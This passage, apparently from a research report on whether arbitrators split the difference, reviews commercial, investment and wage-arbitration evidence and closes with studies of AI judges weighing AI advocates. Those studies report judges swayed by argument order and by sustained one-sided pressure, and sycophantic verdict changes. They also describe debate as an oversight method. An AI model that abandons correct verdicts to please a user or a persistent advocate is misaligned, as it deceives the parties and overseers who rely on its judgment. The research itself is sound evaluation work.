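Counts of awards also leave out most disputes. The companies in PwC's survey settled 57 per cent of theirs on average, through negotiation or mediation, and took only 32 per cent of the remainder to court or arbitration. As a rough calculation, of every 100 disputes:

(100 − 57) × 0.32 ≈ 14

About 14 reached a judge or an arbitrator, and many of those also ended early. Of the business cases the AAA closed in 2024, the parties settled 46 per cent and withdrew 11 per cent, and 33 per cent led to an award.

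The missing cases could bias the counts towards all-or-nothing results. Parties can compromise more easily on an amount than on whether a contract exists. If disputes about amounts settle more often, a larger share of the disputes that tribunals decide will be about liability, and their awards will look decisive regardless of how willing the arbitrators are to compromise.

Counts of awards could miss a chair who predictably splits the difference. If both sides in the hotel case know that the chair always awards half, and each would spend another 500,000 on the hearing, the owner can expect to receive 4.5 million after costs and the builder can expect to pay 5.5 million. Any settlement between those figures leaves both better off, so they should settle before the chair decides the case.

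Selection can also work in the other direction. When the evidence is one-sided, both parties may foresee the result and settle for something close to it. That would leave the close cases, where arbitrators have the most reason, good or bad, to choose a middle figure. If so, the low number of middling awards is stronger evidence against splitting than it first appears. The awards alone cannot show which effect is larger.

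### Damages in investment cases

Investment arbitration should be the best place to test the suspicion that chairs produce compromise awards. ICSID tribunals have three members by default, some of their awards are public, and each side usually submits its own expert valuation. A researcher could calculate where the award fell between the two experts' figures, as in Santa Elena, for every case the investor won.

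The published criticism relies more on impressions. Weber and colleagues cite Alex Lo's complaint about midpoint awards and another lawyer's remark that people often suspect arbitrators of splitting the difference in this field, but they cite no count of where damages fall between the experts' figures. Kapeliuk's results can't provide one, because most of the awards she studied dismissed every claim, and a dismissal doesn't show how a tribunal would value a loss. Boyle and Lewin nevertheless quote a study of repeatedly appointed investment arbitrators, probably hers, as evidence that such arbitrators don't tend to split the difference.

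Even good data on expert figures would need care, because a valuation is a chain of assumptions. In a variation on the hotel case, the owner's expert says that the hotel lost 2 million a year for five years, or 10 million. The builder's expert says it lost 1 million a year for two years, or 2 million. A tribunal might accept the owner's annual figure and the builder's period:

2 × 2 = 4 million

Or it might accept the builder's annual figure and the owner's period:

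1 × 5 = 5 million

Either award could be right on the merits, but a suspicious reader would see a concession to both sides because both awards lie between the experts' figures, at positions of 0.25 and 0.375. Both are below the midpoint of 6 million because the assumptions are multiplied together. If tribunals often accept one expert's view on some points and the other's on the rest, their awards should be scattered across the gap, with many in its lower half, whereas awards that average the experts' totals should bunch at the midpoint.

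### One arbitrator or three

Neither the AAA's 2018 figures nor Colvin and Pike's tables separate sole arbitrators from three-member tribunals. This is the most serious weakness in the counts for testing a theory about the chair. A sole arbitrator has no colleagues to win over, so a low rate of compromise among sole arbitrators does not show how chairs behave.

The mixture could hide a large difference. Suppose that sole arbitrators decided 90 per cent of the AAA's business cases and awarded 41 to 60 per cent of the claim in 4 per cent of them. Tribunals of three decided the other 10 per cent, and did so in 19 per cent of theirs. The overall rate would be:

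0.9 × 4% + 0.1 × 19% = 5.5%

These shares are invented, but they match the published total exactly. The AAA's result is consistent with tribunals of three making awards in the middle range almost five times as often as sole arbitrators, and equally consistent with no difference between them.

Panels of three also tend to hear larger and more complex cases, as Thomson and Orman note for construction. Colvin and Pike's finding that the U shape disappears for large claims might therefore reflect the size of the tribunal, the complexity of the dispute or the optimism of the claimant, and their tables can't separate these explanations.

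Thomson and Orman asked arbitrators who had sat on panels of three how their colleagues affected them. This allows a more direct comparison, though it relies only on the arbitrators' descriptions of themselves.

| On a panel of three, how often | Always or usually | Half the time | Seldom or never |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colleagues' input affected the arbitrator's view of liability or amount | 73% | 20% | 7% |
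| The arbitrator compromised on that view because of their input | 34% | 33% | 33% |
| The award would have been the same from the arbitrator alone | 67% | 25% | 8% |
| The panel's decision was split | 2% | 5% | 93% |

Two-thirds of these arbitrators compromised on their own view at least half the time, yet two-thirds also thought they would usually or always have made the same award alone. Both can be true if the concessions were small or concerned the reasons rather than the sum. Arbitrators may also underestimate how far they moved, since people who have been talked into a figure may later remember it as their own. Thomson and Orman similarly think the answers about colleagues' influence cast doubt on the claim that the award would have been the same.

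The word "compromise" in the question could also cover both honest persuasion and a concession made only to get a signature. Split decisions are rare, but that doesn't help distinguish the two, because either can lead to a unanimous award.

Companies do not seem to see a larger tribunal as a danger. Alternatives' *A Report on Corporate Counsel Arbitration Preferences* (2026) describes a poll of about 20 in-house lawyers at a conference in February of that year. The poll had no question about compromise awards, but 87 per cent rejected a single arbitrator as the default for large disputes, and all wanted the parties to make the appointments. In discussion they valued the deeper deliberation and internal checks of a panel of three. The percentages mean little with so few respondents, but they give no sign that these lawyers expected three arbitrators to bargain away a strong case.

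Thomson and Orman also asked people who had served as the third arbitrator, chosen by two party-appointed colleagues, how often those colleagues were neutral in their behaviour and decisions. Of the 196 who answered, 52 per cent said always or usually, 28 per cent said half the time and 20 per cent said seldom or never. Reisman's premise of a chair caught between two partisans therefore describes some of these panels but not others. Thomson and Orman did not ask the chairs whether they gave more ground when their colleagues were partisan, which is the comparison needed to test his theory.

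## Wage disputes and experiments with human arbitrators

The strongest evidence that arbitrators split the difference comes from pay disputes, especially those involving police officers in New Jersey. Since 1977, state law has required a police union and a town that cannot agree on a new contract to go to an arbitrator, who sets the next pay rise. Lawyers call this interest arbitration because the arbitrator sets the parties' future terms instead of enforcing their existing rights. In conventional arbitration, the arbitrator may choose any figure.

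Kong, Silveira and Tang, in *Risk and Information in Dispute Resolution*, collected 119 conventional awards for New Jersey police and firefighters from 1996 to 2000. The two sides' offers were on average 2.48 percentage points apart, and the average award was only 0.26 points below the midpoint. For a gap of average size, that gives a position in the gap of about 0.4:

0.5 − 0.26 / 2.48 ≈ 0.40

Individual wage awards tend to fall between the two sides' offers. Arbitrators in real wage cases seldom award exactly what either side offered, according to Bloom (1986), in *Empirical Models of Arbitrator Behavior Under Conventional Arbitration*. In some of the commercial counts, by contrast, an average near the middle concealed awards at both ends.

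### When the offers follow the expected award

Suppose a police union and a town both know that arbitrators have recently been awarding pay rises of about 5 per cent. The town offers 3 per cent and the union asks for 7. The arbitrator ignores both figures, studies the town's finances and the pay of nearby police forces, and awards 5 per cent. The award is midway between the two offers only because the parties placed them on either side of the award they expected.

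Economists call this an identification problem because two explanations predict the same data, so no one can tell from the data which is right. Bloom credits the argument to the economists Henry Farber and Orley Ashenfelter. It applies to any count of awards near the midpoint, including counts of commercial awards.

A researcher can't solve the problem just by controlling for the facts of each case. Bazerman and Farber (1983), in *Arbitrator Decision Making*, point out that the arbitrator and the parties always know things that the researcher doesn't. If a town is close to bankruptcy, the union may ask for less, the town may offer less and the arbitrator may award less. A researcher who doesn't know about the town's finances would find that low offers go with low awards and might wrongly conclude that the arbitrator was following the offers.

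The solution is to change the offers while keeping the facts the same, as when the hotel owner doubles the claim without adding documents. Real parties won't do this for a study, so the researchers wrote their own cases and sent them to working arbitrators.

### The same town with different offers

In early 1984 Bloom prepared four cases from the records of New Jersey police disputes, each in a different town. Arbitrators received the bargaining history, both sides' arguments, statistics and a summary of the state's arbitration law. He wrote three versions of each case that differed only in the two sides' final offers. He had noticed that the parties' arguments were never precise enough to support just one figure, so he could alter the offers slightly without making the arguments look odd.

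Bloom mailed 527 exercises to members of the National Academy of Arbitrators and got 55 usable decisions. The table gives the results for two of the towns.

| Town | Employer's and union's offers | Midpoint | Average award | Arbitrators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Bergen | 0% and 9% | 4.5% | 4.30% | 6 |
| North Bergen | 3.5% and 9% | 6.25% | 5.70% | 5 |
| North Bergen | 0% and 14% | 7% | 6.97% | 3 |
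| Camden | 2% and 10% | 6% | 4.93% | 3 |
| Camden | 4% and 8% | 6% | 6.00% | 4 |
| Camden | 6% and 8% | 7% | 6.33% | 3 |

In North Bergen, when the employer offered nothing, the average award was 2.67 percentage points higher if the union demanded 14 per cent rather than 9, although the facts were identical. An arbitrator who split the difference would have awarded 2.5 points more.

Bloom then combined all 55 decisions in a regression, a method for estimating how much each factor contributes to an outcome:

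award = constant + town effect + *b* × midpoint of the offers

The town effect stands for all the facts, because every arbitrator who received a given town saw the same facts. If arbitrators only split the difference, *b* should be 1 and the town should have no effect. If they ignore the offers, *b* should be zero. Bloom estimated *b* at 0.88. The midpoint alone accounted for 45 per cent of the variation in awards, and adding the towns explained almost nothing more. The employer's and union's offers counted about equally.

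Bloom concluded that conventional arbitrators tend to split the difference and pay little further attention to the facts. But he warned against applying this to any individual arbitrator, because only 8 of the 55 awards were exactly at the midpoint. The awards typically differed from the regression's predictions by about 1.4 points, which is a lot when many of the offers were only two to four points apart. Bloom thought that arbitrators probably did weigh the facts, but in such different ways that their judgments looked like random noise in the statistics. Nearly all of them wrote a paragraph justifying the award by the facts, which supports his reading but also shows how little written reasons can reveal about the influence of the offers.

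The regression also overstates how clearly the offers influenced awards more than the facts did. Bloom kept his invented offers close to the real ones, so towns whose facts favoured a high rise also had high offers, which makes it hard for a regression to separate the two effects. Comparisons within a single town separate these effects better, and *Arbitrator Behavior in Public Sector Wage Disputes* (Bloom, 1987) reports them separately. Awards rose with the midpoint of the offers in all four towns, by between 0.37 and 1.38 points for each point the midpoint rose, but the increase was statistically distinguishable from zero in only two.

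The estimate of 0.88 is also imprecise because there were so few decisions. Its standard error implies a 95 per cent range of roughly 0.3 to 1.4. The experiment is therefore good evidence that offers affect awards, but weak evidence that arbitrators consider little else.

### Twenty-five invented disputes

Bazerman and Farber had already tried to separate the offers from the facts more completely. They sent 25 short cases to 584 arbitrators, 59 of whom decided every case. These arbitrators had handled an average of 128 interest arbitrations each.

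Each case was a paragraph about a company and its union. In one, a radio and broadcasting company paid $8.44 an hour, a little more than similar workers earned locally or nationally. Inflation was 11 per cent, the company's outlook was fair, and rises in comparable contracts were about 8 per cent. Management offered 1.4 per cent and the union wanted 13.2 per cent.

The average award in that case was 7.9 per cent. This is close to the midpoint of 7.3 per cent and even closer to the comparable rises of 8 per cent, so one can't tell from this case alone which the arbitrators followed. The other 24 cases make it possible to tell, because Bazerman and Farber varied the factors systematically. They gave each factor, including each side's offer, five levels, and combined them so that every level of one factor appeared exactly once with every level of every other. High offers therefore appeared with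 bad company finances as often as with good ones.

They assumed that an arbitrator combines the offers with a figure suggested by the facts. In simplified form:

award = *w* × average offer + (1 − *w*) × figure implied by the facts

Here *w* is the weight on the offers. An arbitrator who always splits the difference has a *w* of 1, and one who ignores the offers has a *w* of 0. Bazerman and Farber estimated the figure implied by the facts from how the 59 arbitrators responded to those facts across the cases, so it is not an objectively correct wage. For example, the figure rose by nearly half a point for each extra point in comparable settlements, and fell by about two points if the company was in poor or terrible financial health.

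When they assumed that *w* was the same in every case, their estimate was 0.36, so the facts counted for almost twice as much as the offers. But a model in which *w* depended on the gap between the offers fitted the awards better:

| Gap between the offers | Weight on the offers (*w*) | Weight on the facts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| 4.0 points | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| 6.8 points (the average) | 0.35 | 0.65 |
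| 9.5 points | 0.24 | 0.76 |
| 12.2 points | 0.16 | 0.84 |

This pattern makes sense because parties who are a point apart have nearly agreed, and an arbitrator has little reason to impose something very different. If they are 12 points apart, at least one is probably being unreasonable, and the arbitrator needs a guide other than their positions.

Suppose the facts imply a rise of 6 per cent and the employer offers 5. If the union asks for 10, the gap is 5 points and *w* is 0.45. If it asks for 15, the gap is 10 points and *w* falls to 0.22:

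0.45 × 7.5 + 0.55 × 6 ≈ 6.7 per cent

0.22 × 10 + 0.78 × 6 ≈ 6.9 per cent

The union gains only 0.2 points by raising its demand from 10 to 15 per cent. An arbitrator who split the difference would have raised the award by 2.5 points, from 7.5 to 10 per cent. If the union asks for 20 per cent, the formula gives 6.7 per cent again, because the arbitrator gives the offers so little weight. On these figures, the union's best demand is about 14 per cent.

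That calculation assumes the employer doesn't change its offer. If the employer responds to the demand for 15 per cent by lowering its offer from 5 per cent to 2, the award falls to about 6.4 per cent, and the union would have done better to ask for 10. (Bazerman and Farber print 5.1 per cent for this example, apparently because they left out the part of the award that comes from the offers.) An exaggerated demand can influence arbitrators who behave this way, but only slightly.

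#### Do the two experiments conflict?

Bloom thought the 25 cases were too artificial. The offers were unrelated to the facts, so some cases made little sense, with facts that supported a figure far outside both offers. He noted that of 1,522 decisions from this research, 386 matched one side's offer exactly and another 196 fell outside the two offers, both of which are rare in real wage awards.

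He took the 386 exact matches as strong evidence that offers influence arbitrators. The matches do suggest that many arbitrators were reluctant to go beyond what a party had asked for, but this differs from splitting the difference, because an arbitrator who splits never awards one side's whole offer. The 196 decisions outside the offers are even harder to explain as compromises.

The two experiments' results are more similar than their conclusions suggest. Bazerman and Farber's fixed weight of 0.36 is within the wide range of values for *b* that are consistent with Bloom's data. Most of the offers in Bloom's experiment were also close together, and at a gap of 2.4 points Bazerman and Farber's formula would put about two-thirds of the weight on the offers. Both experiments may have found arbitrators deferring to parties who had nearly agreed.

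North Bergen fits this explanation less well. The gap there was 9 points in one version and 14 in another, so the offers should have had little weight. The formula predicts that the higher union demand would raise the award by less than a point, but the award rose by 2.67 points. Bloom also tested whether the weight changed with the gap and found no sign that it did. However, only nine arbitrators decided those two versions of North Bergen, and 55 decisions are probably too few to detect a changing weight reliably.

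#### Anchoring or information?

An arbitrator may follow the offers because of anchoring, the tendency of a number already seen to influence a judgment. Bazerman and Farber's exercise resembles a test for this, because they set the offers without regard to the facts. The offers therefore contained no information about the right wage, but still influenced the awards.

But the arbitrators didn't know that, so they may have treated the offers as information. They also seem to have judged how credible the offers were, since they gave less weight to offers that were far apart. Simple anchoring would not require them to judge credibility. A stricter test would show arbitrators a number they knew to be irrelevant, which neither experiment did.

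### Final-offer arbitration

If arbitrators compromise, the parties have a reason not to make concessions before the hearing, because each concession moves the midpoint against them. Powers (2018), in *An Analysis of Dual-Issue Final-Offer Arbitration*, calls this the "chilling effect" and traces the best-known remedy to a 1966 article by Carl Stevens. Stevens proposed that each side submit a final offer and the arbitrator choose one unchanged. Major League Baseball adopted the idea for salary disputes in the early 1970s, and several American states have used it for police and firefighters, who are usually barred from striking.

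Suppose the arbitrator thinks 5 per cent is right and must choose whichever offer is closer. The employer offers 3. If the union asks for 6, it gets 6, because 6 is closer to 5 than 3 is. If it asks for 9, it gets 3. A higher demand is worth more if it wins but is less likely to win. The parties do not know the arbitrator's figure exactly, so each has a reason to be moderate or, better still, to settle.

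This procedure rules out a compromise award on a single issue, but it also lets researchers study arbitrators' own standards. When an arbitrator chooses the union's 6 over the employer's 3, the figure he or she preferred was presumably above 4.5. Because one choice reveals so little, researchers need hundreds of choices between different pairs of offers to estimate the figures that arbitrators had in mind.

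New Jersey used final-offer arbitration by default until 1996. Kong and colleagues analysed 586 cases from 1978 to 1995 and found that a side was less likely to win when its offer was more aggressive than usual for that kind of case. Arbitrators whose only standard was the midpoint between the two offers would have had no basis for choosing, because both offers are equally far from it. The arbitrators therefore seem to have had some idea of a suitable wage that did not come from the midpoint.

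The unions won 63 per cent of the cases, but *Models of Arbitrator Behavior* (Ashenfelter and Bloom, 1983) concluded that the arbitrators were impartial and applied the same standards as in conventional cases. The unions seem to have won more often because they asked for less. *The Effect of Final-Offer Arbitration on the Salaries of Municipal Police Officers* (Bloom, 1980) found that arbitrated pay settlements were not significantly higher than negotiated ones, despite the unions' victories. Bloom suggested that unions were more afraid of losing than employers were.

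If arbitrators use the same standards in both systems, a conventional award probably reflects more than the two offers. But Bloom later acknowledged that his work with Ashenfelter was not a strong test of mechanical splitting. Their simpler models could not rule it out, although their more detailed ones did.

New Jersey changed its default to conventional arbitration in 1996, partly because people thought the old system favoured unions. Kong and colleagues used a model of the earlier cases to estimate that, under the old rules, the average gap between the two sides' offers in the later cases would have been 0.92 points instead of the actual 2.48. This fits the theory that parties exaggerate when the arbitrator is free to compromise. They may do so even if arbitrators don't actually compromise, because an exaggerated offer is less risky when the arbitrator doesn't have to choose one side's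 offer.

By the same model, conventional awards were on average 0.19 points from the ideal wage, compared with 0.35 under final-offer arbitration. Conventional arbitrators learned less from the parties' offers but could use what they knew more freely. However, the model assumes that a conventional arbitrator awards their best estimate of the ideal wage, so it can't be used to show that arbitrators don't split the difference.

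### Why a wage differs from a contract claim

New Jersey law requires wage arbitrators to consider factors including comparable pay, the cost of living, the town's finances and the interests and welfare of the public. It has no formula for combining these, so two careful arbitrators could reasonably choose raises of 5 and 7 per cent. Bloom observed that there is "no absolute standard" for a fair wage, so he was less troubled by differences between wage arbitrators than he would have been in a court case.

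The parties' offers are also legitimate evidence in a wage dispute. The union and the town have to keep working together, and their offers help show what each could accept. If an arbitrator chooses 6 per cent because the town can afford it and the officers will stay, the award may be right on the merits even though it is halfway between offers of 4 and 8 per cent.

Contract claims usually differ from wage disputes. In the hotel case, the builder either broke the contract or didn't, and its reluctance to pay isn't evidence either way. An arbitrator who picks a middle figure because both sides would accept it has failed to decide that question. The closest equivalent to a wage award is valuing a loss after the tribunal has found liability, as in the Santa Elena land case.

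The wage evidence also has little bearing on the presiding arbitrator's position between two colleagues. The New Jersey system assigns one arbitrator to a case, and the arbitrators in both mail experiments decided alone, so none of them had a colleague's vote to win. If they moved towards the middle, they may have been deferring to the parties' knowledge, saving effort or following a habit of looking fair to both sides. The experiments offered arbitrators no pay and no chance of reappointment by the parties, so the hope of more work could have affected those decisions only through habits formed in earlier cases.

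### One construction dispute, 429 answers

In *Construction Arbitration*, Ossman (2002) put a contract dispute to people in the construction industry. A contractor's crane broke on the same morning that the owner ordered work to stop for a design change. Either event alone would have delayed the project for 30 days. The delay cost a blameless subcontractor $60,000, an amount all the parties agreed on. The owner also claimed $150,000 from the contractor for the delay, and the contractor claimed $90,000 from the owner. Ossman received 429 responses, 142 of them from people who had served as arbitrators.

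| Decision | Share of all respondents |
|---|---|
| The subcontractor receives exactly $60,000 | 94% |
| The owner and the contractor each pay $30,000 and owe each other nothing | 34% |
| The owner pays the full $60,000, with or without more to the contractor | 35% |
| The contractor pays the full $60,000, with or without more to the owner | 18% |

Almost all the respondents gave the subcontractor its whole claim, because nobody disputed its innocence or its loss. Many of them then divided the bill equally between the owner and the contractor, so their willingness to choose a middle result evidently depended on the question. Among respondents who had been arbitrators, 39 per cent divided the bill equally, somewhat more than in the group as a whole. Among lawyers, 43 per cent did.

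An equal division is also easy to defend because both sides had caused the same delay. Each admitted that it could have cut its own delay to seven days but saw no need to, because the other was holding up the work. Many respondents who assigned $30,000 to each side insisted that they had not split the baby but had found both sides responsible. Ossman had also told them to decide by fairness and not to consider themselves bound by the law or the contract, so his results can't show how often they would have divided the bill if told to apply the contract.

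No answer about who should pay won a majority, although everyone had read the same two pages of facts. Ossman had expected people to favour their own side of the industry, but owners and contractors gave similar answers. If arbitrators can differ this much on identical facts, the three members of a tribunal may begin with very different views even if none of them is partisan.

### Sole arbitrators and panels on the same case

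Most counts of awards do not compare panels with sole arbitrators deciding the same case. Aaron (2015), a law professor in Cincinnati, made this comparison by having 63 people watch the same arbitration hearing and then decide the case, some alone and others in panels of three. Eleven of the 16 panels found liability, as did 11 of the 15 sole arbitrators. Aaron had expected the panels to compromise by finding liability more often and then reducing the damages.

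The damages are more suggestive. Among those who found liability, the median award was $1.5 million for panels and $3.5 million for sole arbitrators. Seven of the 11 sole arbitrators chose exactly $3.5 million, while the panels' awards varied more. Panels might have reached lower sums by bargaining, or by catching weaknesses in the claim that one person would miss. One sole arbitrator awarded $130 million, apparently after misreading a promise about 50 million bags as a promise of $50 million in profit, a mistake a colleague might have noticed. Aaron considered the numbers too small to prove anything.

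She also told some participants that the parties had agreed on a minimum and a maximum payment. Half of those who knew about the agreement found no liability or awarded no damages, compared with 4 of the 17 who were not told. Simple anchoring might instead have drawn their awards towards the range between the two figures. But the agreement also guaranteed the claimant some payment, which may have made a harsh decision feel safer, so this was not a clean test of anchoring either.

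#### A change of rules in securities arbitration

A much larger comparison comes from the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which runs arbitrations between American investors and their brokers. Before 30 March 2009, FINRA assigned three arbitrators to claims above $50,000. It then raised the threshold to $100,000, so claims between the two amounts went to one arbitrator.

In *Individual vs. Group Decision-Making*, Gershoni (2019) used this change as a natural experiment, an event outside the researcher's control that works much like an experiment. She compared awards in the affected range before and after the change. She subtracted the change in awards over the same period for smaller claims, which always had one arbitrator, and larger claims, which always had three. This removes the effect of anything that affected all the cases alike, such as the financial crisis.

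Sole arbitrators were about 20 percentage points less likely than panels to award everything or nothing. They were more likely, by almost the same amount, to produce moderate outcomes, which Gershoni defined as awards of 40 to 60 per cent of the claim or recorded settlements. The difference was similar when she compared the same arbitrators sitting alone and chairing a panel, so it was not due only to different people serving in the two roles.

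Part of the increase in moderate outcomes came from settlements, which the parties, not the arbitrator, decide. When Gershoni counted a settlement as moderate only if she would have predicted an award near half of the claim, the increase fell from about 20 points to 10. The smaller increase was still statistically significant in her main analysis, but not when she compared the same arbitrators in both roles.

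Gershoni attributes this to reputation. Both investors and brokerage firms can veto arbitrators whose past awards they dislike, so a sole arbitrator who gives one side everything risks being vetoed in later cases. Panel members face less of this risk because outsiders cannot easily tell which outcome each of them favoured. In disputes within the industry, where arbitrators have less reason to fear a reputation for favouring investors or firms, she found no clear difference between panels and sole arbitrators. This supports her explanation, although her comparison of the same arbitrators sitting alone and on panels in those disputes was too imprecise to rule out a similar effect.

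In these results, moderate outcomes became more common when sole arbitrators replaced panels, which is the opposite of what the voting theory predicts. But both sides had a say in choosing every member of the FINRA panels, because the parties struck and ranked names from a separate list for each seat. The panels therefore did not consist of two party-appointed arbitrators and a chair. Gershoni's evidence counts against the idea that majority voting leads any panel to compromise, but it does not test Reisman's claim about a chair who sits between two partisans.

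## AI judges that must choose between two AI advocates

The arbitrators in the conventional wage experiments could choose any figure. In several AI experiments, by contrast, two AI advocates argue opposite sides of a question and an AI judge must name one side the winner. In the hotel case, such a judge would have to find either that the builder broke the contract or that it didn't. It couldn't choose a middle position, as a team of AI systems can by averaging its members' views. But it could still fail to decide on the merits, for instance by favouring the more skilful advocate or whichever argument it reads first.

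### Fifteen appeals that divided real judges

Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, used legal questions with no agreed answer. They took 15 appeals in which at least one judge had dissented, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. They reasoned that a dissent shows that competent lawyers can disagree about the case. An AI model condensed each case into three paragraphs of facts, two of legal argument and a short statement of the central legal question.

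Four language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, acted as advocates: GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 from OpenAI, Gemini 3 Pro from Google and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from Anthropic. Suttle and Lillis chose them because they differed in skill. Each model wrote five arguments of up to 300 words for each side of each case, working only from the facts and the legal question. It then wrote five more after reading a summary of what the real lawyers had argued. Together the advocates produced 1,200 arguments:

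15 cases × 2 sides × 5 arguments × 2 versions × 4 advocates = 1,200

In each trial, the judge received the facts, the legal question and one argument for each side, written by different advocates and presented in random order. It was instructed to reason step by step and end with a line containing only the winner's name. Suttle and Lillis tested 20 judge configurations, from small models that anyone can download to leading commercial ones, some with more reasoning switched on. They ran 24,000 trials and discarded 35 in which the judge named no clear winner.

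Chance decided which side each advocate argued, so the merits should favour no advocate over many trials. If the quality of advocacy made no difference, each advocate would win about half the time. Suttle and Lillis measure the departure from half for any two advocates:

persuadability = |*m*₁ − *m*₂| / 2*n*

Here *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two advocates' wins and *n* is the number of trials between them. If the stronger advocate wins 75 trials out of 100, the judge's persuadability is:

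|75 − 25| / 200 = 0.25

The scale runs from 0, when the two advocates win equally often, to 0.5, when one of them always wins. A simple model makes the number easier to interpret. Suppose a judge sides with the stronger advocate in half of its cases, regardless of the merits, and decides the other half on its own view. The stronger advocate wins all of the first half and, by luck, about half of the second:

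0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75

If advocacy settled half of the cases, persuadability would therefore be 0.25. In general, the share of cases that advocacy settles is twice the persuadability.

All 20 judges could be swayed to some extent. Averaged over every pairing of advocates, the stronger one won between 58 and about 70 per cent of trials, depending on the judge. When the advocates were most unequal, usually GPT-5.1 against GPT-4o, the stronger won between 63 and just over 90 per cent. The Chinese DeepSeek-chat was the judge at the top of that range, and in the simple model advocacy would have settled about four-fifths of its cases. The large commercial models were harder to sway, with the stronger advocate winning about 60 to 63 per cent of trials on average, as if advocacy had settled a fifth to a quarter of the cases.

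Those figures are not simply error rates. Suttle and Lillis argue that a judge must be open to persuasion to give the parties a hearing, but that always following the better advocate isn't judging. They don't claim to know how persuadable a judge should be. They also tested no human judges, and senior lawyers given the same arguments might also have sided with the stronger advocate 60 per cent of the time.

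### Independent judgment or guesswork

A judge can get a low score for two reasons. It may study the facts, form a view and stick to it whoever argues the other side, or it may be unable to tell a strong argument from a weak one and in effect guess. In both cases each advocate wins about half the time, so the formula gives a number near zero.

Suttle and Lillis ran two further tests to separate these possibilities. In the first, they repeated the trials between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 with the parties and their arguments in the opposite order, which should not change the winner. In the second, they asked each judge to decide the cases without any arguments, then showed it a single argument by GPT-5.1 for the opposite result. The table gives the results for six of the judges.

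| Judge | Average persuadability | Verdicts that changed with the order | Verdicts that changed after one opposing argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, more reasoning | 0.10 | 18% | 11% |
| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | 0.11 | 17% | 17% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, more reasoning (3.1 Pro in the last two columns) | 0.11 | 11% | 7% |
| DeepSeek-chat | 0.19 | 16% | 76% |
| Qwen3-32B, with reasoning | 0.20 | 26% | 93% |
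| GPT-5-nano, minimal reasoning | 0.09 | 58% | 82% |

GPT-5-nano's low score in the first column, which makes it look like the most independent of the six judges, evidently came from an inability to compare two arguments. Reversing the order changed 58 per cent of its verdicts, roughly the rate expected from a coin toss. It also abandoned its original answer in 82 per cent of cases after hearing a single argument against it. The three large commercial models usually kept their original answers, so their low scores are better explained by a view of the case that the advocates did not easily change.

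Eight of the 20 judges consistently favoured either the party presented first or the party presented second. Mistral Small, for example, chose the party presented first only 35 per cent of the time. Others had no overall preference for either position but still changed many verdicts when the order changed.

Some of those changes may be ordinary randomness, since a language model can answer the same question differently on different runs. Without any arguments, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave its most common answer 92 per cent of the time. Two runs of a judge like that could disagree in as many as 15 per cent of cases:

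2 × 0.92 × 0.08 ≈ 0.15

The 11 per cent in the table therefore does not prove that the order influenced Gemini. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave its usual answer 97 per cent of the time, so that much randomness would explain a figure of at most about 6 per cent, but Claude's was 18 per cent. Either the order affected Claude's verdicts or reading two opposed arguments made them less stable.

#### When only one side keeps talking

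Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its verdict in 55 per cent of cases, instead of 11 per cent, when Suttle and Lillis presented the opposing argument as a reply to its first answer. They attribute the difference to sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with their users. They think two opposed advocates largely remove the problem because there is no single user to agree with.

*Jagged Judges* (2026), from Meta, measured this weakness in nine commercial models across 14 tasks, such as deciding whether a text is toxic. Trivial changes, including swapping the order of two opposing arguments, altered between 2 and 9 per cent of verdicts, depending on the judge. Pressure had a much larger effect. When the judge had only two possible verdicts, repeating a made-up claim that other reviewers disagreed had changed 44 per cent of verdicts by the tenth turn, and an AI persuader that adapted its arguments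 to the judge's replies had changed 55 per cent. Claude Opus 4.6 was the steadiest judge under trivial changes but only middling under sustained pressure, so passing the order test did not mean a judge would resist pressure.

On tasks with a known answer, most changes of verdict made the judges less accurate. Of the changes caused by scripted pressure, 56 to 63 per cent were away from the correct verdict, as were 70 per cent of those caused by the AI persuader. This is partly because a judge that starts out mostly right has more right answers to change than wrong ones. The researchers also picked borderline items, which inflated the effect of the milder kinds of pressure. Still, the results are a good reason not to let one side's AI advocate keep arguing with an AI chair while the other side's advocate is silent.

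### Legal substance or style

Persuasion may bring the judge closer to the merits if stronger advocates win by finding better legal points, but not if they win through fluent writing. To test which was happening, Suttle and Lillis had two of the advocates, GPT-4o and GPT-5.1, argue against copies of themselves. One copy had read the real lawyers' arguments and the other had not. The better-informed copy won more often in all eight comparisons, with between 51 and 68 per cent of trials, although only one result was statistically significant by itself. Legal substance evidently had some effect on who won, but a small one.

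Differences between countries also suggest that the judges were not moved by style alone. Language models probably know more American law than Irish law, and in 34 of 40 comparisons the judges were more persuadable in the American cases. Judges moved only by style would have no obvious reason to respond more strongly where they knew more law. However, the difference was statistically significant in only 13 of the 40 comparisons.

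Human readers partly disagreed with the AI judges about which advocates were persuasive. Two law graduates compared 180 pairs of arguments, each pair for the same side of the same case, and chose the argument more likely to persuade a court. They agreed with each other on 100 pairs, when about 90 would be expected by chance. Both rated GPT-5.1 the best advocate. The AI judges consistently ranked GPT-4o the least persuasive, but neither graduate rated it the worst. The AI judges' rankings therefore depended on something that these two readers either missed or considered unimportant.

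### Questions with a known right answer

Researchers who study how people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves have used factual questions to test whether hearing two advocates makes a judge more accurate, which split appeals can't show. In these experiments, called debates, two AI systems defend opposite answers before a person or a weaker AI. The researchers hope that lies will be harder to defend than to expose. They usually compare debate with a single AI adviser that defends one answer, whether or not it is right.

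People do seem to benefit from hearing two AI advocates. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people to judge 121 factual claims about COVID-19. Half held mainstream views about the disease and half held sceptical ones. Two copies of GPT-4o argued against each other for three rounds, citing sources, and the participants could question them. Accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent. With a single AI adviser, which argued for the wrong answer half the time, accuracy fell from 61.4 to 60.0 per cent.

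The second advocate mainly helped people who were already right. Participants with mainstream views switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 9 per cent of debates, compared with 23 per cent of sessions with a single adviser. Sceptical participants improved under both arrangements, with no statistically significant difference between the two. AI judges without special instructions were right in 69.8 per cent of cases after a debate, about the same as people. AI judges instructed to imitate a particular kind of person were right in 78.5 per cent.

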